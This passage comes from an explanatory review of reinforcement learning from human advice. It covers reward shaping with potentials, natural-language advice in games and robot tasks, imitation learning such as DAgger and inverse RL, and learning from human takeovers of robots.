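This rearranges to γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a). The left side is the potential-based bonus, so on average the agent receives what the expert intended. They also argued that the best policy stays the same if Φ starts at zero, because the bonuses then add up to −Φ₀(s, a) = 0.

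On the grid, the agent learned faster than one without advice, even though the same advice had trapped the agent that received it as a flat bonus. On cart-pole, it kept the pole up for 9,982 of a possible 10,000 steps at the end of training. The agent with the flat bonus also did well, at 9,511 steps, because the aim in cart-pole is to keep going as long as possible.

However, the two claims can't both be true in general. If the bonus matches the advice at every step, its total equals the total advice, which can differ between policies. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identifies the error in the original proof, which adds up the bonuses from the first step, when the potential is still zero. When an agent chooses an action at a later time t, only the bonuses from t onwards are still to come, and those add up to −Φₜ(s, a),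 which depends on the action and is no longer zero.

In a test on a 2 × 2 grid, an expert gave the agent extra reward for moving away from the goal. Agents using the original method never settled on the shortest path, even with more exploration. The problem had not appeared in earlier experiments because they used only good advice.

Adding the current potential back when choosing actions fixed the proof, and the corrected agent found the shortest path despite the bad advice. But when the advice was good, it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Rewards for good actions keep pushing Φ further below zero, so the value the agent adds back is more negative than the values that shaped its earlier rewards. The correction therefore biases the agent against the actions the expert recommended.

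Behboudian and colleagues' remedy is to leave the reward alone. In their method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the agent learns its Q-values from the task's reward only, learns Φ from the advice as before, and picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to zero over a fixed number of episodes, after which the advice has no direct influence. PIES found the best path despite bad advice. With good advice, it learned faster than an unadvised agent on the small grid, the 20 × 20 grid and cart-pole. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers matched the length of the fading to the quality of the advice. On the small grid, they faded bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. Someone who doesn't know how good their advice is would have to guess how quickly to fade it.

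The objection doesn't apply to potentials that depend only on the state, even if they change during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the bonuses still cancel if each one uses the old state's potential from when the agent left it and the new state's potential from when the agent reached it, leaving a remainder that is the same for every action. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving a potential throughout training, using a model that processes images and text. Bahrpeyma warns that the cancellation fails if a program replays stored experience and updates only one of the two potentials in each bonus.

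### Slow learning and wrong rewards

Preserving the best policy doesn't mean the agent will find it sooner. If the potential is the straight-line distance to the goal, an agent in a dead end is penalized for every step back out. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) discusses maze experiments in which rewards based on distance to the goal left agents stuck, and others in which the length of the shortest path worked better than simple distance. On a simulated humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only marginal gains in learning speed over ordinary bonuses, but the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to their scale, which made them easier to tune.

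A potential-based bonus also preserves the policy that earns the most task reward when that policy is bad. If the task's reward counts only speed and delivery, a teacher can use potentials to favour the detour round the laptop. The arm may take the detour for a while, but if learning succeeds it will end up going over the laptop. *medR* (2026), on medical treatment, raises this problem for a reward based only on whether patients die. Preserving the best policy under that reward is desirable only if the reward already defines ideal care.

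Papudesi and Huber (2003), in *Learning from Reinforcement and Advice Using Composite Reward Functions*, give the teacher more power. Their bonuses can permanently change the route a robot takes, and limits on their size ensure that it still arrives. In the three-state example, suppose the teacher pays r for each move from the cabinet to halfway. Once halfway, the arm can finish and earn 10, or go back and collect r again before finishing, which is worth 0.9 × (r + 0.9 × 10). Finishing is better as long as r is below 2.11, so the flat bonus of 3 was too large. In general, if the state that the bonus leads to is worth γⁿR, where R is the final reward, the limit is

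r < (1 − γ²)γⁿ⁻¹R.

The limit falls as the robot gets further from the table, so the teacher has the least influence where the robot has the furthest to go. Twenty moves further away, the limit would be only 0.26. This formula assumes a single final reward and no other bonuses. A more general version uses the agent's own Q-values. There is also a lower limit, because large enough penalties on every way out of a loop would keep the robot inside it.

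Papudesi and Huber tried this on a robot finding its way between marked points. After one instruction, the robot left the shortest path and took the route its adviser preferred. In a second instruction, the adviser recommended the reverse move, which would have created a loop, but the limits prevented the loop and the robot still reached its target. Papudesi and Huber limit only the adviser's bonuses and leave the task's own reward alone, because some tasks, such as patrolling a building, require a loop.

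## Advice in ordinary language

The advice in the last two sections came from people who could write in a formal notation or rate a move with a number. Most people who might teach a robot can do neither, but they can say "hold the ball if nobody is near you". An agent that takes such advice has to work out what the sentence means in its environment, including what distance counts as "near", and decide how much to trust it. Either step can fail on its own, and a player who misunderstands good advice may lose the ball in the same way as one who follows bad advice.

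### From an English sentence to a football rule

Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004), in *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, worked on both problems in RoboCup simulated football. Entrants in the RoboCup coach competition instruct a team of simulated players in CLang, a formal language whose rules pair a condition with an order, much like the rule languages of the 1990s. The researchers took 500 CLang statements that teams had produced for the 2003 competition and wrote an English version of each. A program then learned from these pairs to translate English phrases into CLang.

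Translating "If player 2 has the ball, player 2 should pass to player 10" takes four steps:

1. "Player 2 has the ball" becomes a condition, `(bowner our {2})`.
2. "Pass to player 10" becomes an action, `(pass {10})`.
3. "Player 2 should", followed by that action, becomes an order, `(do our {2} (pass {10}))`.
4. "If", followed by the condition and the order, becomes a complete rule, `((bowner our {2}) (do our {2} (pass {10})))`.

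Each pattern leaves a gap for the player's number, so it works for any player. The program learned from 90 per cent of the sentences and was tested on the other 10 per cent. It translated about a third of those completely right and most of the rest mostly right. A mostly right translation can still reverse the advice. In CLang, "No one pass to the goalie" differs from the opposite instruction by one word, `dont` instead of `do`.

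The researchers studied how a learner could use such rules in keepaway, a game in which three keepers try to keep the ball from two takers on a 20-metre square pitch. The keepers earn a constant reward for every moment they keep it. The keeper with the ball can hold it or pass to either teammate, and a learned function estimates how long possession will last after each choice. A separate component, the advice unit, adds 2.0 to the value of an action that a matching rule recommends and subtracts 2.0 from one that a rule advises against. The keeper usually takes the action with the highest total. The 2.0 never changes, but the learned estimate can shift to cancel it. For example, if a recommended pass is worth 7, the estimate can settle at 5.

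Kuhlmann and colleagues wrote four pieces of advice after watching the keepers' early mistakes. They ran five learning trials with each piece and five without advice.

| Advice | What the keeper should do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Hold the ball if no taker is within 8 metres | Consistently longer possession, but no faster learning |
| Quadrant | Pass to a teammate in another quarter of the pitch if no taker is there | Longer possession, but no faster learning |
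| Lane | Pass to a teammate if no taker is in the triangle between the two players | A smaller improvement |
| Edge | Don't pass if both players are in the same 5-metre strip along an edge | No consistent benefit, though one trial seemed to improve |

Keepers with two or more pieces of advice did better than keepers with none, but typically worse than keepers with one. Kuhlmann and colleagues suggest that conflicting rules cancel out. If one rule favors holding and another favors passing, both actions gain 2.0 and the advice doesn't change the choice.

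In all of these trials, the researchers supplied the advice directly as CLang rules instead of in English. They also let the players see in every direction, so the advice unit always correctly determined whether a condition held. The trials are therefore evidence that correct rules help, but they didn't test how a team would perform with the translator's output, in which roughly two in three rules contained some mistake.

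### Learning the words by playing the game

A program can also learn what sentences mean from the results of acting on them. Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2014), in *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*, gave an agent the official 2,083-sentence manual of the strategy game Civilization II. The manual recommends, for instance, building cities on plains or grassland with a river. Nobody told the agent which sentences were advice or which words referred to what. Its only initial clue was that 135 of the 256 labels in the game, such as the names of units, also appeared in the manual.

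On every turn, the agent plays 500 short simulated games from the current position and compares its score with its opponent's at the end of each. To value an action, a neural network picks the sentence that seems most relevant, labels each word as describing an action, a situation or neither, and combines the labelled sentence with facts about the game. Suppose the network picks a sentence about irrigating land near a city. If simulated games in which settlers irrigate go well, the network strengthens the link between the word "irrigate" and that action, and becomes more likely to pick similar sentences. It starts learning from scratch on the next turn, because events such as the arrival of a new technology can change the game abruptly.

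The opponent was the game's own computer player. Branavan and colleagues counted wins within 100 turns across 200 games, and wins in 100 full-length games.

| Agent | Won within 100 turns | Won in full-length games |
|---|---|---|
| Simple linear model, no text | 17.3% | 24.8% |
| Neural network, no text | 26.1% | 31.5% |
| Neural network, scrambled manual | 40.3% | Not tested |
| Neural network, real manual | 53.7% | 65.4% |

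The scrambled manual had the same words in random places, so the network was as large as with the real manual but had no sensible sentences to use. The agent with the scrambled manual still gained 14.2 of the 27.6 points that the real manual added over no text, so about half of the improvement came from something other than the manual's advice, probably the larger network. The figures for full-length games correct higher ones that the researchers published earlier. The game had been crashing more often when the agent was losing, which inflated every win rate.

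The agent also learned when to stop relying on the manual. When Branavan and colleagues mixed in an equal number of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, the agent picked a sentence from the manual 94.2 per cent of the time in the first 25 turns, but only 71.8 per cent over the whole 100. The manual is for beginners and covers little of later play, and the network gave text less weight as the game went on. An agent that used the manual for only the first 50 turns won 53.3 per cent of its games, almost the same as one that used it throughout. But learning which advice to trust in this way depends on hundreds of harmless trials before every move, which a physical robot doesn't get.

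### "Jump on enemies"

People's spoken advice is vaguer than a manual. For *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017) asked five people to explain the video game Mario Bros. to someone who knew nothing about it. None mentioned a distance or a speed. They talked about objects, as in "jump on enemies", without saying where the enemy should be when Mario jumps.

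Krening and colleagues' solution, object-focused advice, links an action to a type of object and lets the agent learn where that action works. For each new position of the object relative to Mario, the agent follows the advice a fixed number of times, such as 25, and records the results. After that, it relies only on its own experience. One agent was advised to jump to the right when it encountered a Goomba, a type of enemy. It learned that this works when the Goomba is a moderate distance to the right but hurts Mario when the Goomba is directly overhead.

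The agent must also distinguish sentences that recommend an action from those that warn against it. The researchers used a program that rates the sentiment of text, treating negative sentences as warnings and all others as advice. This failed on sentences such as "There are holes in the ground you should jump over", which gives advice but mentions something unpleasant. The researchers then split each negative sentence into clauses and reclassified it as advice if at least half the clauses were not negative. This raised accuracy on the free explanations from 56 to 83 per cent.

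Advice starts with a value of +2,000 and a warning with −2,000, and the agent adds up each action's values across all the objects in view. In one case, people recommend walking right for coins but warn against it for enemies, for which they recommend jumping right. When a coin and an enemy are both present, walking right totals zero and jumping right totals +2,000, so the agent jumps. The starting values don't reflect how serious each outcome is. In Krening and colleagues' example, experience later gives walking right a value of 10 for the coin and −50 for the enemy, so the agent learns that an injury matters more than a missed coin.

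The learning trials used answers from a survey in which people matched listed objects to listed actions, so, as in keepaway, the agents didn't have to interpret free speech. After 400 rounds, the agent with the best advice fell into about 16 per cent of the chasms it met, compared with 34 per cent for an agent without advice. An agent given deliberately harmful advice also recovered to 34 per cent. Mediocre advice could be harder to overcome than harmful advice. An agent soon assigns negative values to harmful actions, so almost any other action looks better, but a mediocre action brings a small reward, which gives the agent less reason to switch.

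The way the researchers asked for advice affected its quality. Chasms were the leading cause of death, yet nobody mentioned them when explaining the game freely. When asked to name one action for each object from memory, people answered "jump" almost every time, although a player who only jumps on the spot eventually loses the level. Krening and colleagues attributed this to the effort of fitting an answer to a format while also remembering the game.

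### What language models changed

Later researchers trained networks to turn sentences into rewards. According to the abstracts in the University of Texas at Austin Machine Learning Research Group's *Publications*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney did this in 2019 for 15 tasks in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. With the same amount of play, their agents completed the tasks 60 per cent more often on average than agents without language. In a 2021 thesis, Cannon used descriptions of the same game to direct an agent's attention to parts of the screen, but found that the agent ignored this information as long as it could see its own position.

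These systems had to learn the relevant language from examples collected for the purpose. A large language model has already learned from a great deal of text that laptops and phones are both electronics and that coffee damages them. It can also write code, so it can turn a sentence directly into part of a reward function. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* describes FLEX, which does this. After someone types a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add a missing feature to the robot's reward, widen one that is too specific or remove one that doesn't matter. It also writes a short program to measure each new feature.

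In seven simulated navigation tasks, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 0 is the worst possible behaviour and 1 the best. When the researchers asked the same model, GPT-4o, to rewrite the whole list of features at once, scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.99. Much of the benefit therefore came from dividing the job into smaller questions. Individual steps still went wrong in 8.6 per cent of trials for adding features, 5.7 per cent for widening them and 3.8 per cent for removing them, with 105 trials of each.

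Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated arm carrying coffee, a candle or a bowling ball. They rated FLEX higher than a system that can only add features on task performance, understanding of their intent and avoiding unintended changes. FLEX's advantage over a system that can only remove features was statistically significant only for understanding. The researchers had chosen the preferences in advance, and all were widely shared, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. They acknowledge that the method breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. FLEX also uses language only to decide which features matter, so it ignores the "even further" in "Stay even further away from the laptop".

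In *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Salim and colleagues (2026) used written feedback to refine the gestures that Pepper, a humanoid robot, makes while talking. GPT-4.1 wrote the code for each movement. In each of five rounds, 50 new people watched videos of the robot, rated its gestures from 1 to 5 and could add comments such as "arms barely moved". The researchers trained the model to favour the higher-rated of two gestures. They also added a summary of the comments, the average ratings and the code to its prompt for the next round.

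By the last round, ratings for expressiveness, relevance and fluidity had all risen significantly. The relevance rating for encouraging gestures, for example, rose from 2.00 to 2.78, but no category of gesture gained more than 0.32 in expressiveness. Adding feedback to the prompt helped more overall than training on pairs. The prompt contained ratings and code as well as comments, so the experiment can't show how much the comments contributed.

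The comments also had a broader effect than their writers probably intended. After some viewers objected to arm movements in the first round, the model largely stopped moving the arms in the second. Ratings still improved more in that round than in any other, perhaps because viewers minded a missing gesture less than a jerky or irrelevant one. But by the fifth round the gestures had become less varied.

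### A sentence as a comparison

A program can leave the reward's features unchanged and treat "move farther from the stove" as a choice between the motion the person saw and an imagined one that is farther from the stove but otherwise similar. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) first trained a network on pairs of robot motions with sentences describing how they differ. The network represents each motion as a list of numbers φ and each sentence as a list ψ, so that adding ψ to the first motion's list gives roughly the second's. The imagined motion is then represented by φ + ψ, and the robot never has to perform it.

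The reward model r learns to score the imagined motion above the original. Yang and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for choices, in which the probability that the person prefers the imagined motion is

exp r(φ + ψ) / [exp r(φ + ψ) + exp r(φ)].

If the original motion has a reward of 0 and the imagined motion a reward of 2, the model gives a probability of 0.88 that the person prefers the imagined one. Someone who asks for more distance could have asked for less speed, so they probably care more about distance. The program therefore also compares the requested change with others the person might have requested. If moving more slowly would have had a reward of 0.5, the model gives a probability of 0.82 that the person would prefer more distance. Using both comparisons worked better than using either alone. Each sentence is meant to address one aspect of the motion,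 so a person who wants the arm to move more slowly and further from the table would give two pieces of feedback.

In a test with ten people, a robot arm had to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Each person taught it once with sentences and once by choosing between pairs of motions, giving 20 pieces of feedback each time. Average questionnaire scores were 23.9 per cent higher for sentences. Each answer took 11.3 per cent less time with sentences, even though people had to type, because they watched only one motion. Nine people were satisfied with the speed of sentences and one with the speed of pairs, but eight found pairs convenient, compared with six for sentences. The method can only use feedback about objects in its original training data, so if it had learned only about stoves and pans, it could not use a request about a laptop.

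### "Stay away"

When a robot is carrying a mug past a table, a laptop and a person, the instruction "Stay away" is ambiguous because it could refer to any of the three. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, resolve the ambiguity with a demonstration. They give a language model the instruction, the path the person demonstrated and the shortest path between the same two points, and ask what instruction would explain the difference. If the demonstrated path bends away from the laptop and otherwise follows the shortest route, the answer is "Stay away from the laptop".

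A language model then marks which of the 19 numbers that describe the scene are relevant. The reward model learns by minimising

misfit to the demonstrations + λ × sensitivity to irrelevant numbers,

where λ sets the balance between the two. To measure sensitivity, the program randomly alters a number marked as irrelevant, such as the table's position, and checks how much the predicted reward changes. Deleting irrelevant numbers would be simpler, but a single wrong mark would then permanently hide something important. With a penalty, strong evidence from the demonstrations can outweigh the language model's mistake. Hwang and colleagues report up to 15 per cent better performance than earlier methods that combine language and demonstrations, with up to 4.7 times less data.

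The comparison with the shortest path fails if the demonstration is ambiguous in the same way as the sentence. If the laptop is on the table, for example, a path that avoids one also avoids the other. The language model then returns every reading that fits, and the program trains on all of them. The path is a good example of each instruction, so this is reasonable training data, but the robot can't tell which instruction the person meant until the laptop is moved off the table.

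### "Go near the bowl"

A clear instruction can still be wrong. In one of FLEX's simulated tests, a user who sees only a bowl on the table mistakenly thinks the bowl matters and tells the robot, "Go near the bowl." The robot adds a feature for closeness to the bowl, which does no visible harm at first. Two stages later, the bowl is beside the laptop, and the old instruction makes the robot move the coffee towards the laptop. The robot drops the feature only after the user tells it to ignore the bowl. Unlike the agent playing Mario, this robot has no score that could reveal the mistake.

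False advice can harm learning even when the agent also has a game score to learn from. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper on expert advice, the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" made learning significantly worse in a simple game with no threats, because the rule is wrong whenever the agent needs to go down. The paper reports better results in a block-stacking task when the agent asked for advice only where it was uncertain.

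In *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025), the agent uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of the adviser's reliability as it learns, and decides when a suggestion is worth asking for. Suppose an adviser is equally likely to be good, with 90 per cent of suggestions right, or poor, with 50 per cent right. After one wrong suggestion, the probability that the adviser is good falls from 50 per cent to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 17 per cent.

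Their advisers suggest actions, which need no interpretation. When the advice is in sentences, the same calculation can lower the agent's trust in the teacher for a mistake the language model made. If a teacher is right 95 per cent of the time, a language model interprets them correctly 80 per cent of the time, and advice works only when both are right, it fails 24 per cent of the time. The interpretation is wrong in 83 per cent of those failures (0.20 / 0.24). An agent that responds by trusting the teacher less will throw away good advice. It could instead ask what the teacher meant. Padmakumar and Mooney (2021) trained a system to decide when to ask such questions while helping people find images for online shopping, and it did better than systems with fixed rules about when to ask.

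## Demonstrations, suggested actions and corrections

A teacher can avoid misread sentences by teaching with actions instead of words. The teacher can demonstrate the task, or let the agent act and suggest what it should do next, such as going left at the laptop. The teacher can also correct a motion under way by taking control of a robot's arm or nudging it. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes CR-DAgger, a system that uses a person's nudges without interrupting the robot's own motion. However, actions only show what the teacher did in particular situations, and the agent will have to act in others.

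### Copying the teacher

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is supervised learning. Each recorded state is a training example, and the teacher's action in that state is the correct output. This method, called behavioural cloning, trains a policy to reproduce the teacher's actions. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that later examples will resemble the training data. This assumption fails when a policy controls a robot arm, because each action affects the next state. If the arm drifts a few centimetres off the demonstrated path, it reaches positions that the teacher never recorded. The policy is then less likely to choose the right action, and may move the arm further off the path.

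Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on how much worse a policy can perform than its teacher. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the policy picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the states that the teacher visits. The policy's expected total cost is then at most T²ε higher than the teacher's. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100, the highest total cost possible in 100 steps. The bound therefore allows a policy that is right in 99 per cent of the states the teacher visits to fail at every step.

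This happens if the policy's one error in 100 always falls on the first step and the policy never recovers. If errors are equally likely at every step but still impossible to undo, the probability that the policy has made no mistake after t steps is 0.99ᵗ. On average, it makes about 37 mistakes in 100 steps, compared with about 0.5 in 10 steps, so a task ten times as long leads to roughly 70 times as many mistakes.

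More demonstrations may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart by copying a person's driving on a track with no barriers. The program didn't improve with more laps, because the laps were all much alike and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. Another program copied an expert planner's play in Super Mario Bros. and often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching them, so its play contained no examples of getting unstuck.

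### Labelling the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues' solution, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects examples from the states the learner itself reaches. The teacher performs the task first, and the program trains a policy on that demonstration. The policy then runs, and the teacher gives the action they would have taken in each state it reached. The program adds these new examples to the earlier ones, trains a new policy on all of them and repeats the process. In the racing game, a policy trained this way stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each.

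Under DAgger's assumptions, the extra cost is at most uTε plus a constant, where T is the number of steps, ε is the error rate of the best available policy on the states collected over all the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over immediately. If a mistake adds 1 to the cost and the teacher could correct it at once, u is 1. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.01, the part of the bound that grows with T is then 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1 instead of 100.

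The improvement depends on mistakes being reversible. An arm that drifts can return to its path, but if it spills the coffee and this spoils all the remaining steps, u can be as large as 100, and the bound is no better than before. DAgger also needs a policy that can copy the teacher well in all the collected states, and the number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to uT.

The teacher must also label accurately, which is harder for someone who isn't controlling the robot. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, point out that people get less feedback when the robot doesn't carry out their actions, which may make their labels worse. Kelly and colleagues' variant, HG-DAgger, lets the person take over whenever they choose and learns from their actions.

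### Inferring the reward behind the actions

DAgger copies actions. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng instead looked for a reward that would make the demonstration a good choice. An agent can use that reward to choose another action when the demonstrated one is no longer possible.

A demonstration is hard to interpret because many rewards can explain it. Suppose the arm loses some points for crossing the laptop and some for each metre of height. The low detour and the path across the laptop are both 0.2 metres high, and the high detour is 1 metre high. A person who demonstrates the low detour could have either reward in this table, or any of infinitely many others.

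| Path | 10 points for crossing, 1 per metre | 1 point for crossing, 10 per metre |
|---|---|---|
| Low detour | −0.2 | −2 |
| High detour | −1 | −10 |
| Across the laptop | −10.2 | −3 |

If a box blocks the low detour, an agent with the first reward takes the high detour, while an agent with the second reward goes across the laptop. Every task has other ambiguities too. Doubling a reward doesn't change the best policy, and neither does adding a potential-based bonus. A reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour equally good, so it is consistent with any demonstration.

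Abbeel and Ng showed that an agent can do as well as the teacher without finding the true reward. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features, so a policy's return is the same weighted sum of its discounted feature totals, such as its total time over the laptop. Two policies with equal totals earn equal returns whatever the weights are. If the totals differ by a vector of length δ and the weight vector has length at most 1, the returns differ by at most δ.

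Their algorithm searches for weights under which the teacher beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and repeats until the margin is small. This takes far more computation than copying, because each round requires solving a new reinforcement learning problem. The guarantee also holds only in the environment where the totals match. Once the box blocks the low detour, the arm can't reproduce the teacher's totals, and the choice of weights matters again.

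### Suggesting actions on a budget

An agent that already has a reward can use a teacher's actions to speed up its learning without having to match them. In 1992, Lin had agents replay a teacher's recorded experience as if it were their own. In the same year, Clouse and Utgoff let a teacher watch an agent learn and supply an action when the agent seemed to need one. In Clouse's 1996 thesis, the agent asked for help when it was unsure.

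Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied how a teacher should use a limited number of suggestions. Their teachers were trained agents, which watched other agents learn the arcade game Pac-Man. Each teacher could suggest 1,000 actions, about half the number in one good game. It could use them all at the start, save them for important states, or save them for important states in which the student was about to make a mistake. Torrey and Taylor measured the importance of a state as the gap between its best and worst Q-values:

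I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a).

The importance is 2 for the arm near the laptop, where the Q-values are 1, 2 and 3. It is close to 0 in open space, where every direction is worth about the same, so a suggestion there would be wasted.

When teacher and student were alike, correcting mistakes worked better than advising in important states, which worked better than advising early. Students with the better set of features for describing the game did not benefit significantly from 1,000 early suggestions. A teacher can correct a mistake in advance only if the student announces its next move, so Torrey and Taylor also tried teachers that predicted the move from the student's earlier play. In most pairings these predictions were right about 80 per cent of the time or more, and they made the suggestions more effective. In a simpler task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, the predictions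 were right only about half the time and the benefit mostly disappeared.

Some students had better features than their teachers and could eventually score about 3,800 points a game, compared with the teachers' 2,600. Well-timed suggestions still sped up their learning, and they went on to outperform their teachers because they treated each suggestion as lucky exploration and kept learning from the game's own score. People may find these strategies for timing suggestions harder to follow because they can't look up which moments matter in a table of Q-values.

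### Taking over a real robot

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that combines demonstrations, human takeovers and reinforcement learning. A person usually demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times, then watches the robot practise and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or seems likely to fail. The reward comes from a classifier that uses camera images to detect whether the task is complete. Half the data in each training step comes from demonstrations and takeovers, and the other half from the robot's practice runs.

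The tasks included inserting a memory card into a motherboard, assembling an IKEA shelf and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. HIL-SERL succeeded in every test on every task, mostly after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Policies trained by imitation succeeded 49.7 per cent of the time on average. For most tasks, the imitation method was HG-DAgger, with the same number of practice runs as HIL-SERL and a similar number of human takeovers, so extra human help doesn't explain the difference.

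The researchers also removed some or all of the human input from three tasks. Without demonstrations or takeovers, the robot never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations but no takeovers, its success rate was 100 per cent at flipping an object in a pan, 48 per cent at inserting the memory card and 0 per cent at assembling a car dashboard. Flipping is largely a single practised movement, whereas the other two tasks need constant small adjustments, so the robot has more ways to reach situations the demonstrations don't cover.

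HIL-SERL did much worse in a comparison by Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*. All the methods started with the same 20 demonstrations for each task. These are the success rates of the final policies, working without human help:

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 86.7% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Unscrewing a bottle cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 100% |
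| Fitting a gear | 38.3% | 6.7% | 95.0% |
| Inserting a plug | 5.0% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Routing a cable with two branches | 5.0% | 0% | 95.0% |

ReF-HIL needed 18 to 63 minutes to reach 90 per cent success, so HIL-SERL may have had less time than in its original tests. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports a much smaller gap on five other robot-arm tasks, where its method improved average success by 8.6 per cent over HIL-SERL and needed 57 per cent fewer human interventions. Such a small improvement suggests that HIL-SERL did not fail nearly every time on those tasks. The ranking of these methods probably depends heavily on the task, the training time and how carefully researchers tune the system they compare against.

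### What a takeover says about the moments before it

When a person takes over to correct a robot's mistake, the robot can learn to value the mistake because a success followed it. Suppose the arm swings towards the laptop, the person takes over, and the mug reaches the table five steps later, for a reward of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the swing is credited with a return of 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.9, even though the arm would have failed on its own. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) criticises earlier systems for treating every step of such a run alike. Luo, Xu and colleagues themselves advise against persistent long takeovers that end in success, because these takeovers inflate the robot's estimates of value.

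ReF-HIL counters this by using each takeover as evidence against the actions before it. It takes up to ten of the robot's actions before the takeover and trains the value estimates to rank them below the actions that a policy trained on successful human experience would choose. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) instead trains a model to predict the probability of a takeover and uses that prediction as a warning signal for a robotic hand.

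But the robot may have made its mistake some time before the person supervising it takes over, because the person may be distracted or may wait to see whether it recovers. If they step in just before it hits a tree, the robot learns how to avoid trees at the last moment, but not how to stay on the path. Zhu and colleagues assume that a person takes over when the robot's recent errors add up to more than the person will tolerate. After each takeover, the person rates how late it was, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash they couldn't prevent.

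These ratings also help the program interpret silence, which is good evidence of approval only when the teacher is attentive. If a person with a tolerance of 3 takes over, the errors in the preceding stretch must have added up to more than 3. If they let another stretch pass when their tolerance was 1, its errors came to at most 1, so it was better. But a stretch that they let pass at a tolerance of 4 may be better or worse than one that made them step in at a tolerance of 1, so the program doesn't rank the two.

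The program uses these comparisons to learn a cost for each action, and trains the policy both to copy the person and to avoid high-cost actions. On a simulated motorway with human teachers, cars trained this way crashed or left the road in 34 per cent of drives, compared with 85 per cent for HG-DAgger. An earlier method by Spencer and colleagues, which treats the moments just before a takeover as bad and uninterrupted driving as good, failed in every drive. With less accurate ratings of delay, the new method's failure rate rose to 58 per cent. Its advantage was also smaller at a simulated junction, where it failed in 40 per cent of drives and HG-DAgger in 45 per cent. The two methods completed the turn about equally often.

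Wang studied the timing of 876 corrections that 120 people made to a real robot arm. One model learned from how people corrected the arm, on the assumption that each point of the new motion was better than the matching point of the old one. A second model learned from when they corrected it, on the assumption that the motion got steadily worse until they stepped in. The timing model predicted the moment of the correction to within about 0.9 seconds on average, compared with 1.2 seconds for the first model. Both were good at inferring where the person wanted the arm to go. The results support the idea that people step in as their opinion of a motion declines, but Wang has not yet used the models to train a robot. The data contained only motions that people corrected, so they can't show what it means when a person doesn't step in.

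A takeover can also teach the agent about states it never reached. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) showed the teacher of a simulated car where it would go over the next second, or ten steps, if it repeated its current action. If the teacher took over, the program recorded the teacher's action as better than the car's in the current state and the next four predicted states. After 10,000 steps of training with a human teacher, the car completed 76 per cent of its test drives. The best of the other methods reached 46 per cent, and its teacher controlled the car for 4,900 steps instead of 2,900.

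Labelling more predicted states covers more dangerous situations but makes the labels less reliable. A gentle turn that avoids a parked car from 30 metres away may not be enough from 10. In the driving tests, performance peaked at four steps and then declined.

### "More" and "less"

To take over, a person has to be able to control the robot. Sometimes they only know that it should turn more sharply or slow down. Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*, let teachers correct continuous actions, such as steering angles and speeds, by indicating only a direction. Their method, D-COACH, computes a new target for the action:

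target = a + h × e.

Here, a is the agent's action, e is a fixed step, and h is +1 for "more", −1 for "less" and 0 for no correction. If the steering is 0.2 and the step is 0.1, "more" sets a target of 0.3, and the program trains the policy towards that value in that state. The teacher can keep saying "more" until the turn looks right, whereas DAgger would require them to supply the correct steering value.

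COACH, an earlier version of D-COACH, also learned to predict the teacher's corrections. It made larger changes where the teacher kept correcting in the same direction, and smaller ones where the corrections alternated. D-COACH replaces this prediction with a memory of past corrections that it replays during training. The memory stores the targets rather than the directions of the corrections, so it can go out of date. For example, if a correction set a steering target of 0.3 and the steering has since risen to 0.5, replaying that target pulls the steering back down, although the teacher never asked for less.

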